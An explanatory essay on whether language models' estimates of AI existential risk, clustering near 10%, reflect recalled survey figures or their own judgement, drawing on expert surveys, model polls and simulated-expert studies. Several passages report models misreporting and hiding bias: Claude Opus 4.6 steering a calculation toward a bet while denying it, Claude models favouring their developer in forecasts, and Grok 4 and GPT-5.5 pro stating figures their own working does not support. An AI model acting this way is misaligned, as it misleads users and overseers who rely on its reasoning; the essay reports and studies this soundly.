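# Do Language Models Judge AI Risk or Recite Published Survey Results?

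## The published figures and what it means to recite them

AI researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control over their future. Many have estimated the probability of such an existential catastrophe in surveys, forecasting tournaments and interviews. This probability is informally called p(doom), though definitions of catastrophe vary. The estimates appear in papers, news stories, blogs and encyclopedia entries. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of this kind of text.

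Suppose a civil servant drafting a briefing asks a language model how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The model answers "about 10%" and adds a paragraph on how hard it is to control systems more capable than people. This answer is typical. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) got a median of 10.0% from 241 models and thought it unlikely that the position was an independent judgement. The civil servant cannot tell from the reply whether the model arrived at 10% by weighing the difficulty of control, or picked up the number in training and added the paragraph to fit. How plausible the second explanation is depends on which estimates were in the text the model was trained on.

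### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. The group wrote to every author it could find who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, and offered $50 to take part. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

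Because wording can affect answers, the organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. About half got a general version, which asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter got the same question with a limit of 100 years. The remaining quarter were asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome.

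Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question of a different kind. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the medians and means, and the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) breaks down how many people gave 10% or more.

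| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, through failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

On the general version, the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The standard deviation is 23 percentage points, and the middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70%, by Kauk's count. The median researcher put the risk at 5% and nearly half put it at 10% or more, but neither figure gives much idea of the spread.

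Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet the failure-of-control row has the higher median and the higher mean. Chance differences between the groups who got each version are an unlikely explanation, because the published standard deviations put the 3.2-point gap between the means at about 2.7 standard errors. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent with each other. That inconsistency makes the pair a useful test of whether a model copies survey answers or thinks the question through.

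The forecast dates also differed from question to question. In the pooled forecast, machines have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

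The dates also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that no respondent drew the published curve. Analysts fit a probability distribution to each person's three answers and then aggregate the distributions, and both steps require judgement. A model that answers "2047" is partly repeating the analysts' judgements.

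The survey's results have been consistent over time. In 2022, with far smaller groups, the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%, and the control version had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If a model's training data includes text about all three rounds, "5%" will appear in this context many times. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but its methodology FAQ, written after the journal had published the 2023 paper, still listed the 2024 results as coming soon.

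### The critics and the reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he doubted that most respondents did any careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because respondents had to speculate about extinction without being given a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the list of venues left out AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that the people who answer such invitations are junior or keen to have their voices heard. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has taken money from funders tied to effective altruism,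 a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people who find talk of extinction silly had little reason to decline. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

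Mitchell was partly right about seniority. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. This seems to have made little difference to the result, since 59% of those who did take part gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

The defence of the median against the charge of response bias looks sound. It is weaker for the mean, which a modest surplus of very worried people could raise, and respondents who had thought more about the subject did give somewhat higher numbers. Grace mostly concedes that the forecasts are guesswork. She calls them rough estimates and says that experts contradict themselves when the framing changes. She argues for asking anyway because policy already rests on somebody's guesses, and because the answers refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.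 That seems a fair defence of running the survey, but a model that repeats the median is still repeating a guess, made mostly by people who had not studied the question.

### Forecasters, safety leaders and well-known names

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a different method and produced much lower numbers. Its participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. It ran from June through October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, according to the organisers' notice, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters, 3% for the AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk generally. These medians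 are imprecise because the groups were small. The 95% interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%.

Participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other and to predict each other's views, but hardly any of them changed their minds. The eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters remained after months of argument.

The tournament's organisers also showed that such numbers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They asked some college graduates to give the chance of existential catastrophe as a percentage. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The two sets of answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that it would be strange for a person who means one in a million to write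 5%. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle how much a milder version of the effect influences researchers' answers.

At the other end are people who work on the risk professionally. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. The question did not name AI as the cause. People who think the risk is small seldom make a career of it, so these answers are little evidence of what experts in general think. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote most of the published report, which its human authors then checked. A model later trained on that report will therefore learn these human estimates from text written mostly by another model.

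People who attend a public event are also a self-selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% among attendees of one at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered form of the general question. The alteration was a reference to "unimpeded" advances, which may have raised their answers.

Individual researchers' estimates reach far more readers than any survey does. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list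 higher estimates from other researchers, made on different terms. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk has said around 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, but for a catastrophic outcome rather than extinction specifically. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, which may be the most repeated personal figure. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

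### How a spread of answers becomes one number

Most readers see these results in a shortened form, which is presumably also the form in most training text. According to Scientific American, headlines about the 2023 survey gave versions of the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. They left out the wording about disempowerment, the randomly assigned question versions, and the fact that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Encyclopedia entries on p(doom) cover the survey in one sentence, usually citing the 100-year version with its median of 5% and mean of 14.4%. They then list some forty public figures with a number beside each name and the conditions in footnotes.

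Two of those entries show how much gets lost. Paul Christiano, who did much to invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, appears with 50%. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the estimates behind that figure: a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has by then irreversibly messed up its future in some way. Reading the 50% as a forecast of extinction overstates his estimate by a factor of more than two.

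In 2024 Hinton said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. After allowing for the opinions of everyone he knows, he put it at 10% to 20%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the figure of more than 50%, while Axios reports only the 10% to 20%. A model could learn either one as "Hinton's estimate", depending on which appeared more often in its training data.

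An answer of "about 10%" therefore has no single obvious source. The survey's headline figure is 5%, but 10% is the median for the control version and the lower bound of Hubinger's estimate and of the ranges that Hinton and Amodei give. It is also the threshold in a much-quoted finding from the survey's abstract, that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These matches are a reason to suspect recitation but fall well short of proving it, because several other answers would also have matched a published figure.

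### Recall, imitation and judgement

A *published figure* is any number for AI risk that a survey, a forecasting panel or a named person has made public. A model can have stored such a figure only if it appeared before the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training text ends, though a model that can search the web can look up later ones. Researchers call it *contamination* when the training text includes the answers to a test question. The term comes from exam-style testing, where a high score means little if the model has already seen the answers. Contamination is close to certain for the 2023 survey in any recent model, because the paper has been public since January 2024 and the press covered it heavily.

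With that in place, a model can reach "10%" by three routes, and a single answer may mix them.

*Recall* means producing an answer from a published figure stored during training, whether or not the model cites the figure or could report it on request.

*Expert imitation* means predicting what experts would say. It is easy to confuse with recall, but it does not require having seen the survey results. Someone who knows AI researchers well could guess how they will answer next year's survey, including any new questions, and a model trained on a lot of researchers' writing might do the same. Such a model could match a survey published after its training cutoff, which would show that it can predict researchers' answers but not that it had assessed AI risk itself.

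*Own judgement* means an answer that depends on the considerations bearing on the question and would change if they changed, whatever the experts had said. Suppose engineers found a dependable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its overseers, and no one had yet repeated the surveys. An answer based on own judgement should fall, while a recalled figure would stay the same. If instead the facts about AI were unchanged but the 2023 respondents had, for no good reason, given a median of 20%, only the recalled figure would rise.

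This definition does not require originality. A model takes its arguments about AI risk from human writing, and so do most people. A person who has weighed those arguments and come to a view has exercised judgement, even if every argument was someone else's. The definition also does not imply that a model's own judgement is the most accurate of the three, since a model with poor judgement may be more accurate when it repeats the survey.

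Expert opinion is itself evidence, however, and a sensible judge gives it some weight. Hinton does so openly. His own estimate is more than 50%, which he lowers to 10% to 20% in deference to his colleagues. There is nothing wrong with the second number, but it is less useful to somebody who has already consulted those colleagues.

The civil servant is in that position, because they already have the surveys and are consulting a model to get a second opinion. A second doctor who has read only the first doctor's letter can sincerely agree with it and still add nothing. Averaging two equally good estimates halves the variance of the error if their errors are independent, but leaves it unchanged if one estimate is a copy of the other. A copied estimate is hard to recognize when the model gives its own reasons for it. If five models all give about 10%, the civil servant may take their agreement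 as corroboration when all five answers may come from the same set of human guesses.

Recited figures also go out of date. The tournament forecasts date from 2022 and the large survey from 2023. Axios observed in September 2026 that AI's advances in autonomy, cyber capability and speeding up AI research had, within a single year, changed the conditions on which such estimates were based. A model that recites the 2023 median is repeating what researchers guessed in October of that year, whereas one that makes its own judgement could account for those changes up to its training cutoff, or beyond it with a search tool.

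## What language models say when asked the survey question

On 6 November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's general question, word for word. The models came from OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' systems. Kauk left out models built for narrower jobs such as coding, translation or role-play. Seventeen of the developers are American, 13 are Chinese and three are based elsewhere.

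Many recent models can write out private reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much they reason. Kauk queried each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers, for about $35 in total. The models had no web access, so anything they knew about the surveys came from training. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause of the catastrophe, and an explanation of at most 150 words. At default settings, the models' answers compare with the researchers' as follows.

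| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The typical model's estimate of the risk was twice the typical researcher's, but the models' estimates varied far less. The researchers' mean is also far above their median, while the models' mean and median are almost equal. If each model had imitated a researcher picked at random, the models' answers would have been similarly skewed, with many near zero and a few above 50%. They weren't, so if the models were imitating experts at all, they were imitating some sort of middle position.

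Averaging explains only a small part of why the models' answers vary less than the researchers'. Each model's figure is the mean of five runs, whereas each researcher answered once. Kauk reports that lasting differences between models and settings account for 54% of the variance in single answers, with the rest coming from variation between runs. For five-run means, the share is 85%. These shares imply that single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points instead of 4.6, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation.

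It matters more to the civil servant, who will probably ask only once. By the same rough calculation, one model's answers have a standard deviation of about 4 points around their average, so a model that averages 10% could easily give 6% one time and 14% the next.

### What moved the number and what didn't

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the fitted estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments companies bill by) to 13.2% at $16, roughly doubling the odds. Kauk used price as a proxy for capability and suggests that more capable models may give higher risk estimates.

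Another of Kauk's results is some evidence against that reading. A model sold at a given price in late 2026 is much more capable than one sold at the same price in 2024. If capability pushed estimates up, newer models should have given higher answers than older ones at the same price. Kauk found no clear sign of this. With price held constant, the odds rose by 6% per year of release date, with a 95% interval from an 8% fall to a 22% rise. That interval is wide enough to include a modest effect of capability. But price may also reflect something other than capability, such as a model's size, how much of its training text it retains, or how much work its developer put into shaping its answers.

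The lack of a trend over time is also some evidence that the models are reciting survey results rather than judging the risk themselves. The models were released between May 2023 and November 2026. AI systems changed enormously over that period, but the published survey medians and the models' estimates hardly moved. A model that weighed the evidence for itself might have decided that the good and bad news cancelled out, but it would be a bit surprising if models released throughout the period had all done so.

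Newer models agreed more closely with each other. Kauk split the sample at the median release date, 5 March 2026, and found a standard deviation of 5.5 points among older models and 3.4 among newer ones. Kauk's possible explanations include shared training data, such as published estimates, and similar alignment methods. Alignment is the training that shapes how a model behaves and what it is willing to say. The developer's country made only a small difference. Chinese developers' models had odds about 25% higher than American ones, or roughly two percentage points at this level.

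The amount of reasoning barely affected the estimate. Compared with medium reasoning, the odds were 5% higher with no reasoning and 7% higher at the maximum, and neither difference was statistically significant. More reasoning did raise the upper end of the interval, which was 1.5 points lower with no reasoning than with medium reasoning, and 2.7 points higher at the maximum.

Kauk's template put the probability first and the explanation last. Language models write their text in order, so a model that followed the template with reasoning switched off gave its number before writing any justification. Its explanation therefore cannot be how it reached that number. Yet these models gave about the same number as models that had reasoned at length.

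The figure didn't necessarily come from a survey. People who have thought about a question before can answer it at once, and a model might likewise have formed a settled view by absorbing the arguments in training. The reasoning result is also an average over many models, so it could hide increases in some and decreases in others. Still, it doesn't suggest that a "think harder" setting turns recitation into analysis.

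### The list of causes in the prompt

Kauk gave models four options for the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe. Models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure between companies or countries in 10%, and organisational failures in 1%. Hardly any model chose malicious use. Having only four options may explain part of the apparent agreement on loss of control.

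Those options may also have affected the probability. Kauk sent everything in one message, so each model had the whole list in its prompt before it gave a number. The list described AI-enabled bioterrorism, autonomous weapons spiralling out of control, accidents at careless companies, and AI systems that only appear to be under control. It included no reasons to expect a good outcome. The researchers in 2023 answered the same question without such a list, and one of them complained about having to speculate without a mechanism.

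The list might even push models towards 10% in particular. The researchers' median was 10% on the version of the question about failing to control AI, and one of Kauk's four options describes that failure. A model that has memorised the survey might give the 10% figure because the prompt mentions control. The size of the list's effect is unknown because Kauk analysed only one prompt, in English. Repeating the study without the list would cost another $35 and be well worth doing.

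### Are the answers independent judgements?

Kauk's abstract says that the answers "are not independent judgments", but the discussion section says only that independence is unlikely. The argument is based on how little the answers varied and on the models' explanations, 18% of which mentioned surveys, experts or something similar.

Kauk's program got the 18% figure by counting explanations that contained "survey", "poll", "researcher", "expert", "scholar", "forecaster" or a close variant. It would count "AI researchers have not solved alignment", which doesn't refer to anyone's estimate, and miss "Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%" and "published estimates cluster around 10%", which do. The true share of explanations that rely on human estimates could therefore be higher or lower than 18%.

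Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of where the numbers came from, because models' explanations are often a poor guide to what influenced them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. They added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, an answer below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions step by step until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

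The same team also asked a question much closer to AI risk. They showed models a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with such models. Claude models' answers shifted in favour of Anthropic, their developer, depending on which company the tweet tagged, and the models mostly didn't disclose this bias in their reasoning. GPT models showed no such bias. So the fact that four in five explanations don't mention experts is weak evidence that experts' figures played no part. A mention doesn't prove copying either, since a model may cite a survey to support a number it already had.

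The narrow spread in the models' answers is better evidence of recitation, though it shows only that the models have something in common. They may have memorized the same number, learned from the same arguments, or been trained to avoid extreme answers.

The simplest version of the recitation theory also doesn't explain why the typical model's answer was 10%. A model that recited the researchers' result for this exact question should have answered 5%, or possibly 16%.

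Averaging over runs could hide some recited answers, since a model that answered 5% in some runs and 15% in others would average about 10% without ever having said it. Kauk published the raw replies, so anyone could check how many single answers were exactly 5%. The price trend gives little support to the theory that models recite the survey, because more expensive models, which would presumably remember it better, gave answers further from its 5% median. Their answers were closer to the mean, but headlines about the survey reported the median.

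This objection doesn't rule out looser kinds of recall, because 10% matches several other published figures, and a model might have stored any of them or a rough blend of them all. Kauk suggests that the answer is an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment, and that seems compatible with all the data. But the study has no condition in which recall and judgement would have produced different answers. As a future test, Kauk proposes that developers withhold published estimates from training. "Probably not independent" is a fair reading of the results, but the unqualified statement in the abstract goes beyond them.

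### Informal polls

In at least one clear case, a model misreported the survey's median as 10%. The AI vendor Opper hosts public polls in which up to 50 models answer a user's question. One user asked for a p(doom) based on actual reasoning and "not just parroting" somebody else's estimate. Opper summarised the answers as 10% to 20%. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, answered 10% and cited the 2023 AI Impacts survey as reporting a median of 10% and a 90% range of roughly 2% to 30%. Only the control version had a median of 10%, and the researchers' answers to the general version spread far more widely than 2% to 30%. In the same poll, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B cited the same survey and answered 5%.

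Some models openly defer to surveys. In a debate that Opper staged among six models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its vote for 10% partly because the figure "aligns closely with expert surveys like AI Impacts". It also noted that 10% was the most popular position in the debate. These are single answers to amateur questions, so they can't show how common such reasoning is, only that recall, even faulty recall, can produce a 10% answer.

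Another user tried to rule out recall by telling models to build their own mathematical model of the risk and to use no expert estimate at any stage. Opper reports a median of 21%, and the answers included 1% and 64%. The higher median is hard to interpret because the question covered catastrophic and "suffering" risks as well as existential ones. The wide spread suggests that models' answers diverge when they have to supply their own inputs. Most models guessed three or four probabilities and multiplied them. Hermes 4 405B, for instance, got 27% by multiplying a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 45% chance that alignment fails and a 92% chance that failure is existential.

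In at least two replies, however, the reported answer didn't match the calculation. Grok 4's factors came to 7.8%, but it reported 12% after adding what it called a small term for unforeseen scenarios. GPT-5.5 pro reported 1%, but the formula and inputs it wrote down give about 24%. A reader who looked only at the layout of either reply would have assumed that the calculation produced the reported number.

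Other wordings have produced very different figures. In Opper's poll of five models, which offered probability ranges, Claude Opus 4.6 chose 26% to 50%. In September 2026 the journalist Christian Hintze, in *KI gefragt*, asked the free versions of three chatbots how likely AI was to wipe out humanity this decade. ChatGPT gave 5% to 10% and specified that this meant literal extinction, not a permanent loss of control. That range is close to the typical answer in Kauk's study, although Kauk's question had no deadline and also counted disempowerment. Claude declined to give a number, and Gemini openly relied on the views of leading AI researchers.

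*Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, a forum post from March 2024, reported the model's estimate in its title and argued that the model was doing more than parroting. The post's main reason was that language models can solve logic problems they have never seen. That is a good argument that a model can reason, but the model may not have used that ability to produce this number. The post also observed that smarter models seemed to acknowledge more risk, and Kauk's price trend later showed a similar pattern.

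### A match with a survey, and why it proved little

The first systematic study of this kind asked about the arrival of advanced AI, not its dangers. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 leading models of mid-2024 how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by late 2030, defining it as AI that can understand and learn across a wide range of tasks about as well as people. The models' median was 12.5% in the abstract and 12.25% in the table of results. The team writes in the abstract that this closely aligns with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose pooled forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and takes the match as a sign that models are useful for speculative forecasting.

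The two numbers come from different questions. The models' estimate is for 2030, while the researchers' 10% is for 2027, so the researchers' estimate for 2030 must be higher than 10%. The definitions also differ, as the prompt to the models listed demanding conditions for AGI, such as running a multinational corporation for a year with record profits. The prompt also gave a base rate of 1%, which most of the models started their calculations from. The paper concedes that the prompts were too different for a proper comparison of performance.

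The median of the models' answers matched the survey, but most individual answers did not. They ranged from 3% to 47.6%, and only three of the 16 were within three points of the survey's 10%.

Even if the questions had been identical and every model's answer had been 10%, the result would have been weak validation, because the survey had been public since January 2024, about six months before the team chose its models. A match is good evidence of forecasting ability only if a model without that ability would probably have given a different answer, but a model that had stored the survey would have matched it. Answers from seven of the 16 models did refer to existing predictions, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029.

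Davide and colleagues then gave each model a simulated expert score based on how close its forecast came to the surveyed researchers' 10%, and used those scores to design a new benchmark for AGI forecasting. Mistral Large, which had answered 12%, received 4.98 out of 5. A model would score best by looking up the survey and repeating its figure. Even a model that reached 10% without copying the survey would have shown only that it agreed with the researchers, because nobody knows whether their figure was right.

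### Surveys the models could not have read

A better test uses expert estimates that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff. No study seems to have done this for extinction, but two have done it for a narrower risk, the use of AI in cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes simulated experts as a possible solution to the cost and scarcity of human experts. Some participants worried that the approach lacked empirical support, and there was a strong desire to find out whether it works.

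In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) adapted the Delphi method, a standard procedure in which each expert gives an estimate with reasons, reads an anonymous summary of the others' responses, and then revises. They had five instances of the same model play security specialists with different backgrounds and estimate how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with the help of an AI system of a given ability. Two panels of human experts had already answered the same question in a study released in March 2025. The knowledge cutoffs were September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1, so neither model could have learned the experts' answers in training.

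GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Like the humans, both models gave higher probabilities when the AI system in the question was more capable. The models could not have been recalling the study's results, so this is much stronger evidence than the match with the AGI survey.

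Lorenz and Fritz also checked for recall directly in a related experiment, where the models predicted how well AI agents had scored on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The models' average errors were 4.5 and 4.9 points when they saw the other agents' scores and descriptions, but 18.9 and 13.4 points when they had to state the scores from memory, so they were evidently using the information they were given. GPT-5.1 also responded to new evidence about melting ice sheets. Its median forecasts of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28% when the team added recent observations to an older survey question.

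*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and human experts on a model of ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. They also varied less. The paper notes that this might reflect real agreement, or that one model playing several experts might be less diverse than several people. The estimates from the models in Kauk's study also varied little, even though those models came from 33 developers.

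These results weaken the claim that models can only repeat published numbers. They don't show that the models made their own judgements, because imitating experts could produce the same match. The models also had more help than Kauk's did, because the malware question included a baseline, a 25% chance of success without AI. The human experts had started from the same baseline, so some of the agreement may come from both groups adjusting it by a moderate amount.

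Agreement broke down as the questions moved away from such baselines. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, they asked how many criminal groups would be active if attackers had the most capable AI system in the scenario, starting from a baseline of 10. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. Both models had listed much the same constraints, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, but reached very different estimates. Human extinction has no baseline and is further from recorded experience than any quantity in these studies. Given the cyber results, models that worked out the risk themselves would probably disagree a great deal, so their agreement on 10% looks more like the result of a shared source than of shared reasoning.

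## Rival explanations of a matching answer

Many models could share a source other than a survey. Training text also contains researchers' arguments, many round numbers and, in its later stages, examples of how a careful assistant talks about contested subjects. Any of these could lead a model to an answer near the published figures, and so could a sound assessment of the risk. The table lists six possible causes and, for each, the expected effect of changing the question, the prompt or the training text.

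| Possible cause | New question | New prompt | New training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of one figure | The same number comes back for a different event or deadline, or no number does | New arguments have no effect, but a mention of the survey may bring out its figure | The answer follows the figure if someone alters it |
| A blend of many figures | Small changes of wording make little difference | A mention of one source pulls the answer towards it | Altering one figure moves the answer slightly, altering them all moves it a lot |
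| Expert imitation | The answer goes where experts' answers would go, inconsistencies included | The answer depends on which kind of expert the prompt names | Deleting the figures changes little if experts' other writing remains |
| A round-number habit | Other grave but uncertain events also get 5% or 10% | An unusual scale, such as "1 in X", gives a different probability | Deleting the AI-risk figures changes nothing |
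| A cautious middle position | Other contested risks also get answers that are neither dismissive nor alarming | A request for a blunt or fictional answer moves the number | The answer differs before and after alignment training |
| Own judgement | The answer moves as far as the change in the event warrants | Good arguments move it and irrelevant details don't | Deleting the figures changes little if the arguments remain |

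No single column separates all six causes. If developers deleted every published figure and the model still answered 10%, that would count against recall and blending, but the other four causes would remain possible.

### Blends and imitation

A blend may not be the average of every number a model has read. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would favour the correct solution half the time, yet language models with contradictory training text tend to prefer the correct answer. Correct solutions follow rules that a model can learn, but no such rule connects Musk's 20% with the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it's unclear whether a model would average the two, pick one, or do something else.

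Language models imitate survey respondents with mixed success. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. It also describes work by Kim and Lee, who further trained a model on the General Social Survey. The model filled in people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. Simulated respondents often vary too little, even when their averages match those of humans, so the narrow spread in Kauk's results is not evidence against imitation.

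*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a weaker match between models and experts. When models played security experts answering surveys, their answers varied less than the real experts' and tended towards the centre. Repeated runs of one model agreed with each other more than with the humans. The poor match held across survey years and didn't depend systematically on a model's training cutoff. If the models had been recalling published results, they would probably have done better on surveys from before their cutoffs, so they seem to have failed both to recall the results and to imitate the experts. Lorenz and Fritz got much closer matches, but they gave the models a baseline figure to adjust.

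### Round numbers

The round-number habit has the best direct evidence of the six explanations. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer about 3,100 quiz questions and state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of those numbers were multiples of five, whereas an even spread would give 21%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. The habit weakened on unusual scales but persisted. On a scale from 3 to 38, the models chose multiples of five 58% to 68% of the time, although only seven of the 36 available values are multiples of five.

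Some of the numbers that models give most often look like stock answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. Still, models generally stated higher confidence when they were correct, so a rounded number can reflect a real judgement, though less precisely.

Models also tend to give round numbers outside quizzes. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), 89% to 100% of the percentages in models' investment advice were multiples of five when the models had no web search. With search, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 family. Some of this is probably convention, since human advisers usually recommend round percentages too.

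Models may well have learned from people to favour round numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites one study that found numbers very unevenly distributed in a large training collection, and another that found small and rounded numbers to be more common in British texts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) quotes research by Mellers and colleagues, which found that ordinary human forecasters favour multiples of 10%, while superforecasters are the most likely to use single percentage points. Kauk's prompt invited models to use as many decimal places as they needed, and the median was still 10.0%.

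None of these studies included questions about catastrophes. They make it likely that a model will answer 10% when its estimate is between 7.5% and 12.5%. They don't establish the much stronger claim that models give 10% as a stock answer for any grave but uncertain event. Kauk's price trend is some evidence against that claim, because a universal stock answer would not rise from 7% to 13% with the price of the model.

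Rounding also makes a match weaker evidence of recall. Survey medians tend to be round because respondents, like models, round their answers. Four of the five multiples of five from 5% to 25% are already well-known estimates: 5% and 10% are survey medians, 20% is Musk's figure, and 25% is the median from the summit of safety leaders. A model that chose among those five numbers at random would match a published figure four times out of five. An answer of 16.2% or 0.38% would be far better evidence of recall, because it is hard to see how else a model would arrive at it.

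### The cautious middle

Companies train their models to avoid sounding reckless. On AI risk, 0.1% may sound complacent and 60% alarmist, so 10%, the middle of respectable opinion, is a comfortable answer. A simple pull towards the middle of the scale, like the one in the security surveys, would instead push answers up towards 50%.

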